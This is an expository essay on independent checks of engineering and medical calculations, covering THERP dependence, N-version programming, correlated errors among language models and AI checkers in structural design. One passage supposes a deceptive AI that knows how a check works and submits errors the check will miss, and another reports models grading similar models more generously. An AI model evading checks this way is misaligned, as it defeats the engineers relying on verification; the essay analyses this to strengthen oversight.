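*Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) is the AAPM's current guidance. It covers how to set up a second program, how to test it regularly and how much disagreement should trigger action. The task group had surveyed users in 2012. For the most complex treatments, 34% of respondents said they had not specified a tolerance, which was the most common answer. More than half of users compared the dose at a single point. Practice has changed since, but the survey illustrates how a department can run a second calculation on every patient without having decided what would count as a failure.

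### Japan's recalculated buildings

The largest body of evidence on buildings comes from Japan, where officials discovered in 2005 that an architect had falsified the structural calculations for apartment blocks and hotels. The government wanted to know how widespread the problem was, so NILIM, the national research institute for land and infrastructure, worked with academics and practising engineers to check two samples of buildings against their documents and by recalculation. One sample had 103 buildings from the files of the agencies that examine designs for permits, and the other had 389 apartment blocks and other buildings from around the country.

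The checkers found calculation errors for roughly 25 buildings in the first sample (about 24%) and roughly 50 in the second (about 13%). They judged only about 1% of the buildings not to be earthquake resistant. Most of the errors were modelling errors, in which the designer's model of the structure did not match the real conditions on a point that the rules left to judgement.

These counts come from real buildings, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the recalculation missed. The surveys also concentrated on buildings with relatively severe design conditions, and errors may be less common in ordinary buildings. The counts do show that fresh calculations find many errors that earlier examination missed.

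The gap between 24% and 1% shows that most errors in these buildings' structural calculations were harmless, presumably because safety factors and spare capacity absorbed them, but that does not make such errors harmless in general. Modelling the ends of the 10 m beam as built in would also be harmless if it had ordinary bolted joints, because the beam still passes. With pinned joints, the same error makes it fail. A designer who makes the error cannot know which case applies, so the checker cannot ignore it just because an earlier one did no damage.

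Japan now periodically recalculates a sample of structural calculations. The National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM) uses the results to identify rules that designers tend to misunderstand. Recalculating a sample takes less work than checking every building and can still measure how often designers make mistakes, but it protects only the buildings sampled.

### Surveys and simulations of design offices

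Few researchers have studied how well structural engineers find each other's mistakes. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, looked at three kinds of check: self-checking, detailed checking by an independent engineer, and overview checking, in which someone looks over the whole design for anything implausible. They studied self-checking in undergraduates who reassessed their own examination answers, and surveyed practising engineers about the other two.

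Stewart and Melchers then fitted mathematical models in which the result of a check depends on the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. Their data are measurements, but limited ones, and they call their results preliminary. Students going back over an examination are also a rough stand-in for an engineer with a deadline and a client. The form of the models is the most useful part today, because a single detection rate for "an independent check" leaves out at least three things that a firm can change.

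The figures in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) come from a simulation, although they look more precise. The simulation splits the design of a concrete beam in an office building into small tasks, such as looking up a rule or working out a formula. Each task has an assumed probability of error, about 3 in 100,000 for a routine calculation and about 2 in 100 for an unfamiliar one. When a random draw produces an error, the program multiplies that task's result by a random factor and carries on to the next task. Thousands of runs give a spread of finished designs, some of them wrong.

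With no checking, 78% of the simulated designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a further check by a superior raised it to 89%. Replacing the inexperienced designer with an experienced one added another three percentage points.

A superior's check reduced the simulated probability of structural failure by much more than the gain from 85% to 89% suggests. For an experienced designer working on a single beam, the probability was 5.2 in 1,000 with self-checking alone and 1.0 in 1,000 when a superior also checked the design. It fell this far because the superior's check removed nearly all the designs with far too little reinforcement, although many smaller errors remained. The share of designs with an error is therefore a poor guide to safety, as it was in Japan.

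De Haan and colleagues warn that their results are useful only for comparing one process with another. They took most of the error probabilities from work on people operating equipment and halved them to suit design tasks. The simulated check is also a very simple plausibility test that doesn't recalculate the result. The program compares the result with a range that the designer or superior would find realistic, requires another attempt if it falls outside, and lets a wrong value through after two attempts. In *Measures for structural safety*, van de Loo (2022) later applied the same kind of model to temporary supports for construction, with a third-party check among the safeguards.

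### Checkers who follow the designer

A checker who would find nine errors in ten when working alone may find far fewer after seeing the designer's answer. Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety have a standard way to allow for this, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from a handbook on human error published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The handbook sorts pairs of human actions into five levels of dependence, from zero to complete.

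Let N be the probability that the checker misses an error when working alone. The handbook's formulas for the probability of missing an error that the designer has already made all have the form

P(miss) = d + (1 − d) × N,

where d is a fraction that depends on the level. One can think of d as the share of cases in which the checker simply follows the designer into the error. In the rest, the checker works as if alone and misses the error with probability N. At high dependence d is one half, so the formula becomes (1 + N)/2.

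Suppose the checker working alone misses 1 error in 10 (N = 0.1), and 1% of designs contain an error before the check.

| Dependence | d | Probability of a miss | With N = 0.1 | Designs that keep an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 10% | 0.10% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 0.145% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 0.23% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 0.55% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00% |

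Going from zero to high dependence multiplies the number of faulty designs by 5.5. At high dependence, hiring a better checker hardly helps, because even one who never misses an error when working alone (N = 0) would leave errors in 0.5% of designs. Moving the ordinary checker from high to low dependence, perhaps by withholding the designer's calculation, would reduce the share of faulty designs to 0.145%.

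The model's fractions are less well supported than its formulas suggest. The handbook gives no documented technical basis for them and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts have mostly kept using the original fractions. An analyst also has to judge which level of dependence applies, and the answer can change from one error to the next. If a checker opens the designer's model of the 10 m beam and finds the supports already marked "fixed", dependence is close to complete for that assumption, but it may be close to zero for the floor load if that figure comes from the client's requirements.

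### Using these rates for AI

These figures all concern human errors, not AI errors. Hospital staff made the mistakes behind Kry's 72%, Japanese designers made those in the surveys, and the simulation uses estimates of how often people make mistakes. An AI may make a different mix of errors, and the mix can change the detection rate a great deal even if the check stays the same.

The experiment by Wegener and colleagues gives an idea of how much the catch rate depends on the mix of errors. Of their 30 altered plans, 19 had gross faults, such as the wrong beam energy or density, and 11 had subtle changes to the beam model. When they compared tumour doses, the recalculation caught all 19 gross faults and 7 of the 11 subtle ones, or 26 of 30 (87%). If nine-tenths of a designer's errors were subtle, the same check would catch only about 67% of all the errors.

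For structural calculations, an AI that leaves its arithmetic to a conventional solver should make few arithmetic errors. A larger share of its remaining errors will then be misread drawings and incorrectly modelled supports. As the AI improved, a checker who recalculates from its structural model would catch a smaller share of its errors, because this check mainly finds arithmetic errors and few of those would remain. A checker who starts from the drawings would probably catch a larger share, though no one has measured how much larger.

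Hospitals already apply second calculations to plans made by AI. In *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, a separate program recalculated the dose for each plan, and more than 95% of points had to agree under a gamma test of 3% and 3 mm before treatment could begin. Wegener and colleagues missed more than half of their planted errors with this type of comparison, though they used other software and a different threshold. Their second program took the outlines of the tumour and organs from the plan, so if an AI had drawn one of those outlines in the wrong place, both programs would have calculated the dose to the wrong tissue and their results would have matched.

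The arithmetic of false alarms applies to AI calculations too, because it is the same whoever designed the beam. The basic point about dependence also applies, but the fractions in the handbook describe people and may not fit two copies of a language model.

A firm can measure how many errors its checker catches by planting some. It could take a few hundred finished calculations that it trusts, change the supports in some, leave out a load in others, and record how many of each kind the checker finds. Separate rates for each kind of error are far more useful than one overall rate, because the firm can reweight them when a new model starts making different mistakes. Each kind needs a fairly large sample. If a checker finds all 30 beams with wrong supports, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence, and bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 beams. This would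 be very expensive with human checkers, but an AI checker could do it in a day or so.

Even then, the result applies only to an AI that makes unintentional errors. A deceptive AI that knew how the check worked would submit errors that it would not catch, like the four altered plans that Wegener and colleagues missed when they compared tumour doses.

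## Separate tools and the problem of shared mistakes

A designer and a checker who work separately can still get the same beam wrong, because some beams are harder than others. Suppose each gets 1 beam in 20 wrong, using different software. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1 beam in 400. If both tend to make mistakes on the harder beams, they will both be wrong more often than that. When they also arrive at the same wrong number, the recomputation will not reveal the error.

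### Why separate versions fail on the same tasks

The theory comes from software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Some of these systems run several programs side by side, each written by a separate team to the same specification, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. Engineers call this N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why using separate teams is not enough to prevent simultaneous failures.

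Their model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the versions that programmers might write. Let θ(x) be the probability that such a version fails on task x, so that θ is high for hard tasks and low for easy ones. Two versions drawn independently both fail on that task with probability

θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

The overall rate is the average of this over all the tasks that come up. Writing E for the average, and using the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², gives

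P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

(E[θ])² is the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from task to task. It can't be negative, so multiplying the rates never overstates the risk that both versions fail. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if every task is equally hard.

Suppose that θ, the probability that a version fails on a given task, is 0.5 on a tenth of the tasks and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 5% of tasks overall. On a hard task, both fail a quarter of the time, so the joint failure rate across all tasks is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%. This is ten times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying the two overall failure rates. If the designer has failed, the task must be a hard one, so the checker's chance of failing on it is 50%, not 5%.

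Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that θ is almost impossible to measure for a given task with human programmers, because it would take many independently written programs. With a language model it is easy to measure. A firm can take a beam calculation whose correct answer it knows, give it to the same model 100 times in fresh contexts, and count the wrong answers. If the model is wrong in 10 runs, a second copy will usually expose the error. If it is wrong in all 100, a second copy is useless for that beam, and an engineer comparing the results will see no sign of a problem.

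Failing together does not yet let a wrong design through. A recomputation misses an error only if both results are wrong and agree within the tolerance:

P(wrong result passes) = P(both wrong) × P(results agree, given that both are wrong).

The correct moment for the 10 m beam with pinned ends is 441 kNm, but the designer assumed built-in ends and got 294 kNm. A checker who correctly takes the ends as pinned but misreads the span as 9 m gets 357 kNm. Both results are wrong, but they differ by 21%, so somebody will look into it. A checker who also assumes built-in ends gets exactly 294 kNm. Two slips in arithmetic or in reading a dimension rarely match because there are many ways to make them, whereas two people who choose wrongly between two standard supports must make the same choice.

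Eckhardt and Lee count both cases as failures because they have in mind a critical system that cannot safely hand over control when its programs disagree. A design office can stop and check the drawings, losing some time, so a second calculation is more useful there than the same redundancy would be in flight.

### Making the methods differ

If the designer and the checker use deliberately different methods, the tasks that are hard for one need not be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller added this to the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and

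P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same tasks and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly.

Suppose the designer still fails half the time on a tenth of the tasks, and the checker's method also fails half the time on a tenth. If it is the same tenth, both fail on 2.5% of tasks, as before. If only half of the hard tasks coincide, the rate drops to 1.25%. If none do, the two never fail together, which is better than independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they think some difference between methods is realistic and will usually help.

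A checker needs to be accurate as well as independent. If the designer fails on 5% of tasks and an independent checker fails at random on 60%, both would fail on 5% × 60% = 3% of tasks. Using a second copy of the designer's own method as the checker would reduce this to 2.5%.

Checking the beam with a different solver changes the method only slightly. Calculating the moment that the joint's bolts can carry, which was 22 kNm for the fin plate, changes it much more, because that calculation uses none of the reasoning that led the designer to assume built-in ends. An engineer can still get the bolt calculation wrong, but probably not on the same beams that the designer got wrong.

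Enforced separation can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 and its successors, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing did so because diverse software would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against such errors. If the specification is wrong, two teams that are not allowed to talk will both build to it. Bridge designers face the same choice when they decide how much a checker may discuss with the designer.

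### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experiment is in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

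Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

Writing the versions in different states did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and a particular California version failed on every one of those tests. The California version failed 936 times in a million tests, so by chance alone the two would be expected to fail together less than once.

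Some of the shared faults resemble structural modelling errors. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson blame neither fault on the specification. The student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the common mistakes.

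About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in two or more programs. One possible reason they suggest is that compilers and tests remove the unusual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, something similar probably happens in a design office. An engineer's own checking removes the typing errors, and whoever does the second calculation is more likely to repeat the errors that remain.

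Redundancy improved average reliability in the experiment, though critics often cite it as a failure for redundancy. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the result was on average about ten times as reliable as a single version. The results varied widely, and some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The count of 1,255 also includes tests on which the versions failed in different ways, so it overstates how often a comparison would have missed the problem. The students wrote only a few hundred lines of Pascal, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that the result applies to other programs.

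Voting worked there because no test caused more than 8 of the 27 versions to fail, so the correct answer usually had a majority. It works much less well when a task is hard for most versions. In the earlier example, with θ at 0.5 on a tenth of the tasks, at least two of three versions fail on half of the hard ones. If their wrong answers match, a majority vote is wrong on 5% of all tasks, the same rate as a single version. At θ = 0.6 the vote is worse than a single version. Requiring all three to agree, and investigating whenever they don't, lets through wrong answers on only 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25% of all tasks at θ = 0.5. A firm that runs three AIs on the same beam should therefore investigate any disagreement rather than let two outvote the third.

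### Language models that make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gives shared training background and reference materials as reasons programmers misread a specification in the same way. Language models probably have more in common than two students do, because their developers train them on much of the same public text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, which is very close to what a recomputation depends on. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random choice would give 33% agreement, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time.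 On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would give 13%, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, the same rise in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared architecture (8).

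In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Raw agreement is misleading because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore take the amount by which agreement exceeds chance and divide it by the maximum possible excess. The result is 0 for a pair that agrees no more than independent models would and 1 for a pair that always agrees.

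The same experiments give a reason to prefer recomputation to review. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Recomputation avoids this bias because the checker never sees the designer's answer, though the checker can still make the same mistake as the designer.

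All of these models are much weaker than today's, and general-knowledge questions are very different from structural analysis. Multiple choice also makes it easy for models to give the same wrong answer. A bending moment can take any value, so the 60% figure is surely too high for slips in calculating one. It may be closer for decisions such as fixed or pinned, which are also choices among a few options.

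### How much a different model family helps

A common precaution is to take the checking model from a different family, meaning a different line of related models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this to the test with 15 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from five families. Pairs of models judged the same fixed claims on up to five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a pair and a dataset. What Gorbett and colleagues call false agreement occurs when both models accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

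p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

This has the same form as the results for programs. The product on the left is the value expected under independence, and the rest is the overlap. In the example where θ is 0.5 on a tenth of the tasks, ρ is 0.47.

Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with the second probe was 8.4% for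 both kinds of pair, and with the first it was still one percentage point lower for mixed pairs. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

We can see why by applying the formula to a hypothetical designing AI that gets the supports wrong on 10% of beams, using the correlations from the first kind of probe.

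| Checking AI | Its own error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Switching to a checker from a different model family is worthwhile if the new checker is at least as accurate. A firm that accepts a less accurate checker just to get a different one can easily lose the whole benefit of switching.

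These correlations come from true-or-false judgements on general topics, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the models that had it, so the last column can't be read as a forecast for beam calculations. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers. A firm would do better to test its own pair of models by giving both a few hundred beam problems with known answers and counting those that both get wrong in the same way. Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

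They also describe a test that needs no known answers. The tester asks each model separately whether it accepts "this joint can carry 294 kNm" and "this joint cannot carry 294 kNm". Exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot expose the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. For example, two models that consistently mistake a fin plate for a rigid joint would pass.

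### The Institution of Structural Engineers' rules

In a companion document to *Calculation models* that covers language models, the Institution of Structural Engineers tells engineers not to expect an AI to do their checks for them. It applies this to the check categories used for British highway structures. In categories 0 and 1, designers may use a language model to look for omissions or inconsistencies in their own work, but once the work goes out for review, a competent, professionally licensed person must check it and accept responsibility. In categories 2 and 3, the handover documents must also record which language model the designer used, and the checker should not use the same one or any tool built on the same underlying model. The Institution warns that many company tools are "wrappers", meaning a firm's own interface around a commercial model, so tools with different names may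 miss the same errors.

The ban on sharing a model has good support. Two copies of one model have the same θ on every task, so the variance term applies in full even if the tools have different names. The warning about wrappers also looks well founded. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. A firm that designed with one and checked with the other could have followed the rule in good faith and still had almost no separation. Asking the vendor may not settle whether two tools are related, but comparing their wrong answers on a set of test questions would quickly reveal a pair like this.

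Following the rule still gives only weak assurance. It allows two closely related models from one developer, as long as they count as different models, and it sets no standard for how good the checking model must be. Gorbett and colleagues' evidence suggests that even changing to a different model family removes only a small part of the overlap. The wording also leaves a gap in categories 0 and 1, where the checker must be human but the ban on using the designer's model does not apply, so a human checker can ask the same model how the joint behaves and reintroduce the shared mistake.

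The Institution argues for a human checker because language models lack the experience and judgement to recognise subtle but serious errors. Its guidance illustrates their limits with an answer that GPT-4 gave in June 2025, but models have improved greatly since then, and this argument will keep getting weaker. The evidence on correlated errors supports another argument for a human checker, which may last longer. Suppose that two models' error rates fall from 10% to 2% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. Both are then wrong on 1.2% of beams instead of 4.2%, which is safer, but the second model exposes only 39% of the first one's errors, down from 58%. As models improve, a second model becomes less useful for catching the remaining errors, and a checker who makes different mistakes becomes relatively more valuable.

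It is an open question whether human engineers make different mistakes from the models, and no one seems to have measured how much their errors overlap on structural calculations. Engineers learn from many of the same textbooks as the models, and the CROSS reports include several human designers who misjudged how a joint would behave. But a person who visits the site or telephones the fabricator has information that neither model had, and that may matter more than any difference in reasoning.

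### Three solvers and one reading

An AI can now operate several analysis programs at once, so it can easily produce matching results that are little evidence of a correct calculation. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written description of a frame into input for ETABS, SAP2000 and OpenSees, three established packages from two separate sources. The system is intended as a convenience, since firms use different packages, and the paper does not present it as a check.

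One group of agents reads the description, works out the nodes, members, supports, materials and loads, and puts them in a single structured file. A second group translates that file into the input language of each package. Geng and colleagues tested the system on 20 frames, ten times per frame for each package. Seven of the 600 runs failed, none in SAP2000, two in ETABS and five in OpenSees, mostly because of differences in syntax.

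Comparing the three packages' results would catch most translation errors like these, as well as a bug in one of the solvers. It would not catch a misreading in the first stage, such as treating the ends of the 10 m beam as fixed, because all three packages would receive the same mistake. A report that lists three well-known programs in agreement will still look very convincing. The 20 test frames provide little evidence about this risk, because their descriptions stated the supports explicitly and every frame had fixed bases.

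A firm with a limited budget should spend it on a second reading rather than more solvers. Suppose that an AI misreads 5% of frames and that an established solver is wrong on 1 in 10,000. One reading with three solvers still leaves nearly 5% of frames wrong. Two separate readings with one solver, if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, leave about 2% wrong in the worst case, where all the shared misreadings match.

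### Verifying the output instead of the tool

Aviation guidance allows engineers to use tools they do not fully trust. DO-178C is the main guidance on aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools used to write and check that software. The US regulator's circular, the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, matches its European counterpart as closely as practicable, and both build on DO-178C. Under this guidance, a tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it works reliably for its intended purpose, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. As Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools*, a tool does not need to be qualified if its output goes through DO-178C's own verification process.

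How much qualification a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) separates development tools, such as compilers, which can put errors into the software, from verification tools, which cannot insert errors but may fail to detect them. Pothon describes a more demanding case, in which a company uses a verification tool's results to justify dropping another check as well.

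These distinctions fit AI in structural design fairly well. An AI that sizes the 10 m beam is like a compiler, while one that checks the beam is a verification tool. If the firm then skips an engineer's check of the joint because the AI has passed the beam, it is using the AI's result to replace a different check, and it needs much stronger grounds for relying on that result.

Qualifying a language model would be very hard, and it is usually easier to verify each result. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, lists what DO-330 requires: a document that defines what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, a verification plan, procedures for reporting anomalies, and strict control over which version people use. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification. That is a burden even for a conventional program under active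 development, and few people could define the limits of a language model's coverage, let alone redefine them every few months.

The rule also applies to tools used to build or check other tools. FAS, a forum that answers industry questions about the aviation guidance, says that for the four most demanding of the five qualification levels, such a tool must be qualified unless somebody verifies its output. If an AI writes a small program that checks beams, the firm can either verify the program's answer for every beam or qualify the program, which requires verifying what the AI wrote.

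Verifying the beam calculation in the aviation sense requires checking how the AI read the drawings as well as its arithmetic, so running the AI's own input file through SAP2000 would not be enough.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also checked the output instead of the tool when it let an AI plan drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Signals take too long for anyone to steer the rover from Earth, so planners plot a series of waypoints and send the whole route in advance. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints for two drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025, from orbital images and slope data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. The rover then drove 210 m and 246 m.

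JPL had a simulator that the rover team uses every day, as Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains. This established tool, which contains no language model, recomputed the consequences of each plan whatever its origin, so JPL did not need to establish that Claude was a reliable planner in general.

The one correction that Anthropic describes came from rover drivers, who reviewed the plan using images from the rover's ground-level cameras that Claude had not seen. The images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Sand is a serious hazard, and an earlier rover, Spirit, got permanently stuck in it in 2009. A simulator can calculate where the wheels will go, but it can only account for terrain that is included in its input data.

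Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in presenting the drives favourably, though JPL's account agrees on the main facts. Neither organisation reports how many bad plans the simulator would have stopped, and two successful drives provide little evidence about that number. Even if 1 plan in 5 would fail, two drives in a row would both succeed 64% of the time.

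## Rough checks and sanity bounds

Setting up a second team or program to recompute a result takes time, so engineers first check the result quickly by hand, for example by testing whether the forces at the supports add up to the load. These checks use almost none of the designer's reasoning, so they work the same way on an AI's calculation as on a person's. They usually catch results that are badly wrong but often miss plausible errors.

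### How engineers notice a wrong result

For *Quick Methods*, Hanson (2006) interviewed 35 structural engineers from nine design firms and asked each to describe times when a result had looked unreasonable. They recalled 67 instances and added 20 examples of common problems. In 23 of these 87 cases, engineers found the problem by comparison, such as checking a hand calculation against the computer's result or running the same structure through two programs. They found 22 through previous experience, 7 with rules of thumb, and 5 by tracing the loads down to the foundations. In 14 cases, about one in six, somebody found the problem during or after construction.

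These counts show how much engineers depend on experience, though they don't measure detection rates. A firm can't hand that experience to a new checker, so Hanson drew up ten questions that a junior engineer could ask, including whether the building weighs what they expect, why some beams differ in size when most are the same, and whether the connection details match the assumptions in the analysis. In *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (2020), Hanson later sorted 145 pieces of information from the same interviews, with extreme values as a separate category, and concluded that training in quality control should rely heavily on comparison.

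The last of the ten questions is whether the main members are similar in size to those in similar projects. Brosnan (2008), in *Human Error and Structural Engineering*, objected to checking a design against other projects' drawings because engineers already tend to fit familiar solutions to new problems without going back to the basic parameters. A past design can also be wrong, or right for a reason that no longer applies. Hanson partly meets the objection by telling the engineer to ask whether the two projects ought to differ. The comparison is still more useful for finding beams that need a closer check than for accepting beams of a familiar size.

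### Six tests on the 10 m beam

The table applies six common tests to the floor beam, first with its ends modelled as built in and then as pinned.

| Test | What the checker expects | Built-in ends | Pinned ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | kN/m × m² gives kNm | kNm | kNm |
| Total load against reactions | 35.25 × 10 = 352.5 kN | 352.5 kN | 352.5 kN |
| Symmetry | Equal forces at the two ends | 176 kN each | 176 kN each |
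| Limiting cases | Peak moment from 220 to 441 kNm | 294 kNm | 441 kNm |
| Simpler model | End and mid-span moments add up to 441 kNm | 294 + 147 | 0 + 441 |
| Past designs | Depth near 1/24 of the span, or 417 mm | 450 mm | 450 mm |

Both models pass every test, although only one of them can describe the real beam.

The range in the fourth row comes from the equilibrium of half the beam. If the two ends are alike, the end moment and the mid-span moment must add up to wL²/8, however stiff the joints are. Stiffer joints only move moment from the middle to the ends. With pinned ends the middle takes all of it, so the peak is wL²/8 = 441 kNm. As the joints get stiffer, the peak falls until the two moments are equal, at half of wL²/8 each:

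wL²/16 = 35.25 × 10² / 16 = 220 kNm.

Beyond that point the end moment is larger, reaching wL²/12 = 294 kNm when the ends are fully built in. The peak therefore lies between wL²/16 and wL²/8 for any degree of fixity, as long as the ends are alike and the load is even. Both 294 and 441 kNm are inside this range, so the test can't be used to distinguish built-in ends from pinned ones. Checking units doesn't help either, because the two formulas differ only in their divisors, 12 and 8, which have no units.

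The same tests are much better at finding mistakes in the load. A designer who forgets the safety factors gets reactions of 250 kN instead of 352.5 kN. The moment is then 208 kNm with built-in ends, just below the range, but 313 kNm with pinned ends, which passes. Leaving out the ceiling from the earlier example lowers the reactions by 13.5 kN, or 4%. The difference is small, but adding up a load involves no approximation, so the checker can insist on close agreement. The checker has to work out the expected total from the drawings, because the ceiling would be missing from the designer's input file too.

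One of Hanson's ten questions, about connection details, reveals the false assumption. Answering it takes no arithmetic, only a look at the joint. For structures that behave somewhere between two extremes, Hanson also recommends analysing both extremes and designing for the worse. For this beam, that would mean a heavier section than it would need with ordinary bolted joints, so examining the joint first is cheaper.

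### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked and seawater flooded in. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of 24 large hollow cells. Where the cells met, they left small triangular shafts, called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater. The tricell walls had to hold back this water, and one of them failed. According to OGJ's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the operator's investigators found that the finite element analysis had underestimated the shear forces, which tend to slice through a wall, by 47% where the failure occurred. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, technical adviser to the investigation,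 gives the same figure, while Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, puts the underestimate at about 43%.

A hand calculation would have exposed this. A strip of tricell wall acts as a beam that carries water pressure instead of a floor, and by symmetry each end carries half the total load. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, works through a simplified 5 m wall under a pressure of one unit. The shear at each end is exactly 5/2 = 2.5. The formula for a beam with built-in ends gives an end moment of 5²/12 = 2.08, which is on the safe side because the corner of a real tricell rotates a little. A finite element model of the whole tricell gave the same shear and about seven-eighths of the moment.

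The computer results needed more care than the hand calculation. NAFEMS obtained the exact shear by adding up the forces at the model's nodes. When it used the stresses inside the elements instead, the answer depended on which side of the section it took them from, and still varied by about 20% of the true value on the finest mesh.

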